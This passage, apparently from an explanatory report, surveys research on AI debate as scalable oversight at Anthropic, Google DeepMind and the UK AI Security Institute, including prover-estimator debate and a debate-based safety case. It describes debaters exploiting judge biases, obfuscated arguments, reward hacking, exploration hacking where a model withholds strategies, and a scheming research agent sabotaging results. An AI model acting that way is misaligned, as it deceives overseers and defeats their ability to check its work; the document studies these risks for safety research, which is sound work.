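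### Reasons to continue, and the limits

The 2024 results were encouraging partly because earlier debates between models had gone badly. The NYU group had found that debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater, but the 2024 experiments found a large one. Researchers could also improve debaters without knowing the correct answers, by rewarding them for winning, and judges became more accurate as a result. Khan and colleagues wrote that this indicated that optimising for persuasiveness can make models more truthful, and that it opened the way to training models through debate.

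The remaining errors looked fixable too. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its evidence badly, often missing a quotation that would have settled the question. Better models should make this mistake less often. They will also defend wrong answers better, but in this study the honest side gained more from improvements in skill.

Khan and colleagues were clear about several limits:

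- **Hidden texts.** Besides reasoning better than their judges, future models may know things they cannot easily cite.
- **Verified quotations.** Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.
- **Honest models.** The results may not carry over to deceptive debaters.
- **Short texts.** The stories were about 8,000 tokens long, or roughly 6,000 words, whereas a scientific question may depend on a whole literature.

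The researchers had also tried tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not improve on the judge's own answers. Debaters assigned a wrong answer in these tasks often conceded, whereas QuALITY's long, ambiguous stories usually contain something to quote for either side.

The study also did not use reinforcement learning to train models to win debates. Selecting the best of 16 arguments imitates a moderate amount of training, but a model trained over thousands of debates may discover tricks that never appear among 16 attempts. Radhakrishnan's 50 training steps were an early test of this. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* later reported training models through debate on mathematics problems.

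### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic's interest in AI oversight was broader than debate. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had listed "scaling supervision" first among the research directions the company was most excited about. In January 2025, its Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which includes debate as a way to build better oversight with the help of AI systems, alongside splitting tasks into parts and prover-verifier games. The team wrote that there had already been substantial work of this kind and that it would be "excited to see more".

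It also proposed an experiment in which debate could be tested against a judge with known weaknesses:

1. Start with an accurate reward and deliberately add systematic errors to it.
2. Make sure the model understands those errors, for example by describing them in its instructions.
3. Train the model on the faulty reward, with debate or another method added to correct it.
4. Measure how well the model does on the original, accurate reward.

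This would address a case the QuALITY experiments mostly left out, in which a model can predict its judge's errors and learn to exploit them. But the team said that its recommendations were not a list of its current projects, and that it lacked the capacity to pursue many of the recommendations. The document therefore shows that Anthropic still thought debate was worth studying, but not that its own staff were studying it.

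No title or summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog from January 2025 to July 2026 mentions debate. Many entries are about auditing models for hidden goals, monitoring their behavior, and testing whether they would sabotage their developers' work. Some deal with the problem that debate was meant to solve. In June 2025 the team introduced a way to draw out a model's skills without human labels, and in April 2026 it reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Neither method requires a judge to follow an argument between two models.

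This suggests that Anthropic's published work moved towards other kinds of oversight some time after Leike arrived from OpenAI in 2024, but it does not show that work on debate stopped. The blog was never a full record of Anthropic's debate research, since it omits Radhakrishnan's update and the paper by Khan and colleagues. It also contains no announcement that the company gave debate up, or explanation of why it might have.

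Researchers elsewhere have continued to study debate using Anthropic's models. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and the slightly weaker Opus 4.5 as the judge, among other pairs, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. They found that debate did better than consultancy once the judge was capable enough. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as one of its debaters, with weaker judges. Selecting better arguments raised accuracy, but improving both sides together, as the Anthropic-NYU plan had relied on, worked no better than improving one side against an unchanging critic.

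## Google DeepMind: disappointing results blamed on weak judges

Most of the encouraging results for debate up to 2024 came from experiments with questions about stories that the judge could not read. Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps with mathematics, logic and science questions when the judge sees everything the debaters see, and found little or no benefit. Its researchers thought the debaters had argued well but the judges, which were language models, had judged badly. They planned to train better judges first, then debaters. By July 2026, debate took up most of the oversight team's effort.

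### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues wanted to test judges who were less able than the debaters, as well as judges who lacked a text. They took nine sets of questions and gave each question one right and one wrong answer:

| Type | Question sets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text | The text |
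| Nothing hidden | GPQA without the explanation; MMLU, school and college subjects; TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, artificial logic puzzles; GSM8KQA, school mathematics solved in code | Ability |
| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so on the picture questions it judged debates between copies of itself.

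Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. The debater wrote four versions of each speech, and the same model picked the most persuasive. The researchers used 128 questions from each set, and the whole study took about five million model calls.

Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, a result that earlier studies had shown only for QuALITY. The comparison with the naive baseline depended on the task and the judge:

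| Judge | Debate with hidden text | Debate with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than baseline | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the picture questions, debate and the naive baseline did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11). On questions with a hidden text, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read that text.

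Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. They also thought Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were uninformative when nothing was hidden from it, because it was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose results they took to indicate a small benefit or none. Both exclusions are reasonable, but they remove the two judges that debate made worse. The positive result for GPT-3.5 is also weak evidence. If debate had no effect and the four judges' results were independent, at least one judge would have a *p*-value of 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time.

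The researchers then varied the set-up. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting one debater see the other's speech before replying. Giving the judge six worked examples did not help much. Picking the best of four speeches made debaters more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called the results for rounds and speech selection mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, but added that trained debaters might make better use of extra rounds.

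### When the debater chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with a new condition, open debate. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would have chosen, as a model in training usually would, and the other has to oppose it. The researchers reused their existing debate transcripts and worked out which side the model would have chosen.

The model would have chosen the right answer to most questions, from 71% of those with pictures to 88% of those with a hidden text. In open consultancy, it convinced judges about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, judges accepted slightly fewer of its right answers than in open consultancy, and far fewer of its wrong ones.

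The judge's overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, rewards 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A judge who accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones rewards 64 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Both judges pick the correct answer 74 times, but the first rewards nearly twice as many wrong answers.

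This is probably the study's best evidence for debate, since it concerns the verdicts that would be used in training. But training with debate would also reward fewer of the model's correct answers. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with debate.

### Three disappointments

Amplified oversight was one of three "big bets" for Google DeepMind's safety group, alongside testing models for dangerous capabilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a review of the group's work, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, listed three ways in which the debate experiments challenged expectations:

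- In theory, a debate about a hidden text should help the judge about as much as reading the text, or even more. Judges did significantly worse with debates.
- When nothing was hidden, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one.
- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate.

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that debate will succeed in the long run only if stronger debaters make judges more accurate. If a method's benefits stay the same while models improve, it will eventually be too weak to supervise them.

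The evidence on this point came from a tournament between five debaters. Four were different models, and the fifth was Gemini 1.5 Pro with each speech selected from four attempts. Each debater gave only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings. All five argued more persuasively for right answers than for wrong ones. When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, the more persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little.

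Khan and colleagues had found that the honest side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear trend like this and thought the earlier result might not generalise well beyond QuALITY. They suggested that debaters matter more when the judge depends on them for information.

Their paper had described the findings as weakly promising for debate, while the group's later review of the same results emphasised what had gone wrong. Debate looks promising compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but disappointing compared with what the theory led people to expect.

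### Why the researchers blamed the judges

Shah and colleagues wrote that, in their qualitative judgement, the debaters' arguments seemed quite good and the models were not very good at judging them. Kenton and colleagues had read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, all on questions with nothing hidden. They attributed the errors as follows:

| Main cause of the error | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
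|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The judge was inattentive | 0 | 2 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

The logic puzzle results fit the weak-judge diagnosis well. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still got the answer wrong. The same model played both debaters and this judge, which means it could find a flaw when arguing but fail to recognise a correct objection when judging.

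Kenton and colleagues suggested that ordinary training might explain this. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so models have had much less practice at deciding between opposing arguments. The judges also favoured answers in a particular position more strongly in debates than in the other conditions. Asking them to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspected that weak judges were relying on their own reasoning and ignoring better reasoning from the debaters.

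The case for blaming weak judges is weaker outside the logic puzzles. On TruthfulQA, the judge was mainly at fault in only three of the 12 errors, and ambiguous questions caused half of them. Even a better judge might not have known which interpretation the question writers intended.

The review of errors also did not cover debates in which the text was hidden from the judge, so it does not explain why judges did worse in those debates than when they could read the text. The honest debater may have left out the passage the judge needed, a problem that training the judge would not fix. Such omissions often occurred in the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong.

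### The plan, and what could prove it wrong

The team planned to train language models to be better stand-ins for human judges, then train the debaters and check whether this closed the gaps in the earlier results. Kenton and colleagues had also suggested experiments with human judges.

The judges are a good place to start because debaters rewarded for winning will learn whatever persuades the judge, including tricks that exploit its weaknesses. At FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

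Blaming the judges could protect debate from any null result if researchers can always call the next judge too weak as well. But the diagnosis does make predictions that could fail:

1. A model trained to judge debates should become more accurate on the same transcripts, and this improvement should be larger than any improvement in its unaided answers.
2. Careful people should gain more from those transcripts than the untrained models did. Carro and colleagues' later finding, that debates helped people but not weaker models, is in line with this.
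3. With good judges, stronger debaters and extra rounds should start to help.
4. Judges who read a debate about a hidden text should come closer to the accuracy of judges who read the text.

The weak-judge explanation would lose support if training improved a judge's answers equally with and without a debate, because the judge would only have become better at the questions. It would also lose support if good human judges gained nothing from transcripts in which the honest debater had found the flaw. If judges improved but did no better with stronger debaters, weak judging could explain some of the earlier results but not the one that mattered most for debate's future.

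If debate works only when the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters, it will not solve the problem it was designed for. The diagnosis that the judges were too weak is testable, but Shah and colleagues did not say how much improvement they expected from better judges, how weak a judge should still benefit, or what result would make them stop.

### Why the group turned away from sparse autoencoders but not debate

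The same group decided differently about sparse autoencoders, which were a main focus of its interpretability research in 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hoped many of these features would match concepts people recognise and so help explain what the model was doing.

The interpretability team had designed two improved kinds of sparse autoencoder and released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two of Google's open models. The team then tried to use sparse autoencoders for various practical tasks. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the results were mostly negative and that the team moved most of its effort to other topics. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discussed this change in a talk titled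 "Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability" at the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025).

The group had also dropped its research into why some networks suddenly start to perform well on new examples long after they have mastered their training examples. Its explanation correctly predicted new cases, but the hoped-for safety benefits mostly did not appear. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the group would not invest more in this kind of research because it had more promising work to do.

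Neither of the group's reviews compares the decisions on debate and sparse autoencoders, so any explanation of why they differed is an inference. The most important reason may be how far each method had been developed. The interpretability team had built its tools and tried to use them, whereas the debate team had only prompted existing models to argue. The theory offers guarantees only for debaters that have finished training, so a null result with untrained debaters does not contradict it, although it makes the method look less promising.

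The interpretability researchers also had alternatives that could be useful immediately. They worked on probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, and helped build them into Google's protections against misuse. A ready substitute for debate is harder to find.

The oversight team has explored one alternative, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a model for a series of steps that together cheat its overseer. The alternative rewards each step only for how useful the overseer expects it to be, not for how later steps turn out. This removes the incentive for cheating that takes several steps, even if the overseer would not have noticed it. But the overseer still has to judge each step, so a single misleading answer could still earn a reward.

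The debate researchers could also point to a specific fault to fix, the weak judges. That was a reasonable argument for another round of experiments in 2024, but it will become less convincing if better judges do not produce better results.

### Debate in a group that now works mainly on products

Debate was also part of Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The plan assumes that AI systems can become more capable than people. Samuel Albanie, an author of both the plan and the 2024 debate study, told Filan in episode 45 of AXRP that amplified oversight, which includes debate, was meant to provide a good learning signal for training.

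Albanie also explained why the group keeps a varied set of projects. Powerful AI might arrive soon, so the group wants methods it could put into practice at short notice. If it takes longer, research that would make little sense in the fastest scenarios would have time to produce results. He did not name debate as an example, but debate still needs trained judges and debaters, so it fits better with the longer-term research.

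Shah and colleagues did not expect oversight to be enough, because a model could behave badly in new situations even if oversight had worked perfectly in training. They also wanted monitoring, measures of the model's uncertainty, and training on cases designed to make it fail.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that he had first become worried about AI partly because people might struggle to follow the arguments of superhuman systems. Current models do not yet present that problem, so he did not think success in aligning them was much evidence about future ones. This is a reason to keep studying debate even if today's models can be supervised without it.

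But Shah also told Wiblin, the podcast's host, that his team now mostly knew what to do and needed people who could do it inside a large company. A change that makes Gemini, Google's main model, safer can unexpectedly affect its other abilities. In the medium term, he expected the case for Gemini's safety to rest mainly on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in case it cannot be trusted.

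Shah and Farquhar confirm this shift in the July 2026 review, writing that the group now focuses more on getting safety measures into Google's products. It had previously avoided the immediate priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. It now thinks progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over to the systems that will soon speed up AI research.

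The amplified-oversight team, which is only one part of this group, had put most of its effort, especially recently, into experiments on different forms of debate, but had not yet published them. It had also contributed to theoretical work on obfuscated arguments, including prover-estimator debate, in which one debater gives probabilities for the other's claims. The review shows that this team remained committed to debate, but it does not establish that the whole safety group considered debate a priority. It also does not cover whether training the judges had worked.

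In another study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, the team examined how AI can help people check facts in a model's output. Sophie Bridgers, a researcher in the group with a background in cognitive science, had already presented the group's work on helping human raters in a July talk, *Scalable Oversight* (2024). According to Shah and Farquhar, evidence that an AI system collected helped the raters a lot, but showing them details such as the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced overall accuracy.

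This complicates the plan to make model judges more like people. Human judges may do better with evidence alone than with a persuasive explanation of it, as GPT-4-Turbo did when Khan and colleagues gave it quotations without arguments. An opponent in a debate can challenge the explanation, but the fact-checking result doesn't show whether that would keep people from trusting it too much.

Google DeepMind researchers had begun to make a more immediate case for debate before the July review. At the London workshop in March 2026, Kenton spoke about why scalable oversight is relevant as AI systems become more capable. In a shorter talk, his colleague Rory Greig presented evidence that debate can reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. According to the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* summary, debate did this by making it harder for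 models to manipulate the judge.

The team has since published that work as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the judgements that people make in RLHF. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues explain that a model trained this way learns to fool its judge into giving high rewards for bad answers, and that adding an opponent reduces the problem.

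They connect the result to tasks that developers already care about. Automated tests can show whether a program runs correctly, but not fully whether other programmers will find it easy to maintain. A developer might use a language model to judge that, and the model being trained might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate could therefore help train current products, so a group focused on those products has a reason to continue with it before anyone needs to supervise a superhuman system.

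## The UK AI Security Institute: repairing the theory first

Google DeepMind's researchers responded to disappointing experiments by planning better ones. At the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Irving was chief scientist, a new Alignment Team started with the theory instead. In May 2025 it made debate the first subject of its research agenda, although the theory at the time predicted debate would fail. The team thought different debate rules might remove the reason for that prediction, and wanted to pay outside mathematicians to help find them.

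### Why a government team chose debate

UK AISI's agenda is about AI systems that might cause serious harm on their own initiative and outside human control. The institute wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond human level. It planned to write a safety case for a promising method before the method was ready. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe in a given use. Each claim the team could not yet support would become a research problem, ideally one that specialists in an established field could work on without first learning all about AI safety. Jacob Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* described the team's two jobs as writing these arguments and funding the research needed to support them.

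The team began with honesty because many of the ways an AI system could do great harm involve deception. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, or let it do safety research with less fear of sabotage. And honesty is easier to define than most other goals and can sometimes be checked.

The team also wanted asymptotic guarantees, its term for proofs that a training process will produce a system with some desired property given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Experiments on current models may be weak evidence about much stronger ones, and formally verifying a whole AI system may be too hard. Debate suits this approach because it is a game with fixed rules and rewards, so mathematicians can work out which strategies win.

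Under the existing rules, dishonest strategies could win, because an honest debater might need exponentially more computing power to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. UK AISI was optimistic about finding a way around this problem, perhaps partly because it depends on rules that require the honest debater to locate the flaw. Irving and two colleagues had already found rules that avoided the problem, though these had a drawback.

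### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras released *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) as a preprint in November 2023, shortly before Irving left Google DeepMind. The 2018 theory had assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Under the new protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems whose behavior is partly random.

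The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For the calculation with 1,024 steps, Alice would write down every step, not just a few intermediate results. Bob could check each step and point to a bad one, so the judge would still have little to do.

This deals with the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. To argue in full that the number has no factors, a dishonest debater would have to rule out up to about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors, while the honest debater only has to write out a primality test and the proof that it works.

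But many honest arguments are also too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a program. The model would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. Doubly-efficient debate therefore stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano accepted in 2020.

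### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, goes back to examining one branch of the argument at a time. Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into pieces. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each piece is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
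2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. A trusted random process draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities. If these answers imply something different from Bob's earlier estimate, Alice gains or loses depending on whether she named the right direction.
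5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim and replaces the random draw.

Leaving aside the weight given to each round, Alice's reward is

*s*(*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability for a claim and *v* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob gets the negative of her reward. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

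Suppose Alice claims that a program works because all three of its parts work. In fact one part has a bug. Both debaters know this, but neither has any idea which part. Under the old rules Bob would have to choose a part to attack and would miss the bug two times out of three.

Under the new rules Bob can say that the program has a 0% chance of working, that exactly one part is faulty, and that each part therefore has a 2/3 chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She now has to choose a part and say which way Bob's 2/3 is wrong. If she says "too low", her average reward is

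(2/3)(1 − 2/3) + (1/3)(0 − 2/3) = 2/9 − 2/9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gains Alice nothing on average. Although she built the confusing argument, she can't benefit from it unless she knows more than Bob about where it fails.

Now suppose the program works and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. Alice knows all three parts are sound, so she picks any of them, says "too low", and gains 1/3 every time. Bob could avoid this by rating each part as almost certainly sound, but that would contradict his claim that the program has no chance of working, and Alice would collect her reward in step 4.

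The example also shows why the debaters need to know the same things. If Alice secretly knew which part had the bug, she could choose a sound part, say "too low", and gain 1/3 even though her original claim was false. After Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) published *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account of the protocol, a reader called Gurkenglas asked about this case. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

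In harder cases, how Bob should choose his probabilities is less obvious. The proof starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a strategy that can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove that difference. After a limited number of adjustments, none of her available strategies can distinguish the two by more than a small margin.

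Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the correct answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would still have to find him by training. The bound on his computing power also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

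### The stability assumption

Bob's dishonest estimates in the example were completely wrong about the program but only 1/3 wrong about each part. If Alice then splits a part into three smaller parts that must all work, he can spread the error again, so each estimate is only 1/9 wrong. After ten rounds, each estimate is only about 1/59,000 wrong, which leaves Alice very little error to point out in any of them.

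The stability assumption limits how fast errors can shrink in this way. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most *ρε*. A smaller *ρ* means a sturdier argument. Here are two arguments with three true subclaims each:

| The conclusion needs | *ρ* | Least error per subclaim if Bob wrongly gives the conclusion 0% | The same after ten rounds |
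|---|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims | 3 | 1/3 | About 1 in 59,000 |
| Any two of the three | 1.5 | 2/3 | About 1 in 58 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make each round count *ρ* times as much as the one before, so that catching Bob late outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. With *d* rounds, training needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal, compared with about *q*^*d* under the old rules if Bob chose subclaims at random. The new protocol therefore helps a lot when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion and some of them could be wrong. When every step has to hold, *ρ* equals *q* and this advantage disappears.

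Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the claim that most studies find a drug effective as an example of a stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives *ρ* = 4 regardless of the number of studies. A mathematical proof is unstable because one wrong step can invalidate it. They suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

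Much expert knowledge may fall between these cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that a stable argument would be possible given enough independent pieces of evidence, but that it was unclear how often such evidence exists or whether a human judge could tell that it was independent. The original definition of stability also contained an error that affected the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses their definition.

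If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety.

Barnes thought this left the original problem largely unsolved. She was "really impressed" by the technical work, but wrote that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In 2020 she and Christiano had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could always be safe by ignoring both. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in their post.

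Her objection is strong because debate is most needed for conclusions that people can't reach by simpler means. Still, the new result provides rewards under which debaters gain nothing by obfuscating, which is more than an instruction to judges to ignore suspicious arguments. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded. But the protocol will be useful only if stable arguments are common on the questions people care about, which the theorem doesn't establish.

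### The safety case and its four claims

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the institute asked what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. They imagined an AI company using an agent to do AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by making up results.

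The safety case depends on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement, and the agent is not holding back | No reliable way to show that it is not holding back |
| An agent that plays this well gives correct answers, except in a small share of cases | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Unstable arguments and systematic human error |
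| The share of errors stays small in use | Debate training continues while the agent works | Too slow to help where one error could be disastrous |
| The errors that remain cannot cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle errors that add up, or agents that coordinate across sessions |

The gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, where a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. Training would then seem to have finished while both debaters were still holding something back. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, including training one debater further to see whether it can suddenly beat the other, but say that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee.

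To support the second claim, they imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every possible argument to its end and has a simulated human judge assess each one. Running it would take far too much computation. Real debate is meant to reach the same result by following a single path. Developers would have to show both that real debate gives the same answer as the exhaustive one and that this answer would be right.

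Even the exhaustive debate could be wrong if the judges share a bias. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not, and Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Prover-estimator debate also lacks the cross-examination that OpenAI's team had used against ambiguity, so a prover could define a word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who saw only one of them would not notice.

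The fourth claim depends partly on whether the agent makes too few errors to carry out sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and makes errors in 0.1% of them, or about ten. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a scheming agent chooses where those errors fall. The claim then holds only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten bad actions. They do not think this would be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they say that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

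### From gaps to grants

The agenda presented these gaps as open problems for other researchers. On the theoretical side, UK AISI asked for ways to convert unstable arguments into stable ones, protocols that still work when judges make systematic errors, and a formal definition of honesty. Debate currently rewards correct answers, which is a stricter target than honesty, so aiming only for honesty might require less stability and less computing power.

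The list also includes experiments, such as building a dataset to test whether obfuscated arguments arise in AI debates, or changing a debater's estimates slightly to see whether the outcome changes. Researchers could also train models to hold back and then try to detect it. The team thought existing problems could keep ten times as many theorists busy as were then working on alignment.

In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving invited academics and non-profits to apply to the institute for grants of up to £200,000. The team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund according to Resolution, which several team members later founded. UK AISI recruited expert advisers for the project from inside and outside AI safety. One of them, the Boston University computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, supported the search for provable guarantees because a solution has to hold up under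 optimisation pressure.

Some of this work does not depend on debate succeeding. One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to "pan out" but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. The team agreed that it was important for some of the resulting ideas to be independent of debate.

### Objections to the programme

Pfau and Barnes disagreed about how much the prover-estimator result should change people's minds, and their exchange led them to discuss the cost of debate training. Pfau expected language models to keep applying what they learn on checkable tasks reasonably well to questions that are harder to check. He thought debate training would be worthwhile if it made this more reliable at an acceptable cost, so its practical value "hinges on how expensive it is".

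Pfau suggested testing whether stable arguments exist by having models debate whether a textbook used one theorem to prove another. The judge would not see the proof, and a dishonest debater could describe a different proof that was also correct. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and he was not sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

The institute acknowledges in its safety case that experts often know things by rules of thumb, and that turning these into step-by-step arguments might take enormous trees of subclaims. A commenter on the version that UK AISI posted online added that debaters would probably keep improving with more training. Developers would then need a way to tell when the debaters were good enough to bring out what the model knows.

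The same commenter thought the safety case had moved most of the difficulty into exploration hacking. If developers could make a model reveal everything it knows that they can verify, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem. The institute's researchers saw exploration hacking as better defined than detecting scheming, because a developer only has to show that the model is not passing up reward. A better-defined problem may be easier to study, but that doesn't mean a general solution is easier to find.

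Charlie Steiner objected that judges might have a consistent bias, such as rating negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can steer the debate towards claims the judge gets wrong. Bob's estimates may become inconsistent if he predicts the judge's mistakes, but he may lose in the last round if he ignores them.

Irving agreed that this is "a big issue". He replied that the exhaustive debate has to be safe before a shortcut to it can be, and that systematic human bias can undermine that debate from the start. He was especially worried about using AI systems for safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

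His proposed remedy was to assume that judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would check whether such errors could change the answer and, if so, report uncertainty. A commenter worried about philosophical questions doubted that this would be enough, because judges facing unfamiliar questions may become confused or need a very long time to think. Irving compared the situation to using Newtonian physics while knowing roughly where it stops working. People would get no answer to some questions, but he thought they could probably manage unless they were competing against systems that had those answers.

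Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". Someone on the institute's side replied that honesty has a better chance in debates that narrow to a single claim, because a debater can lose over one manipulative or inconsistent step. But they were "pretty unsure" and wanted to see what happened in experiments once models could debate better.

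### Irving's view in 2026

Irving was still interested in debates between people, and wrote in the 2025 discussion that the institute hoped to make more of them happen. He also wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and, as in her own project, a requirement that answers be very reliable. Irving said he had recently made the same point to Pfau.

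Irving returned to Barnes's experiments in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which host Tom Reed recorded on 29 June 2026. He noted that people had discovered obfuscated arguments by experiment, although the problem is easy to describe in theory. He then said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

He said this a year after he and his colleagues published prover-estimator debate. The two positions are compatible, because the 2025 result applies only when stable arguments exist and both debaters know the same things. But his interview answer is much closer to Barnes's assessment than the paper's title is. The July 2026 revision keeps "Avoiding Obfuscation" in the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

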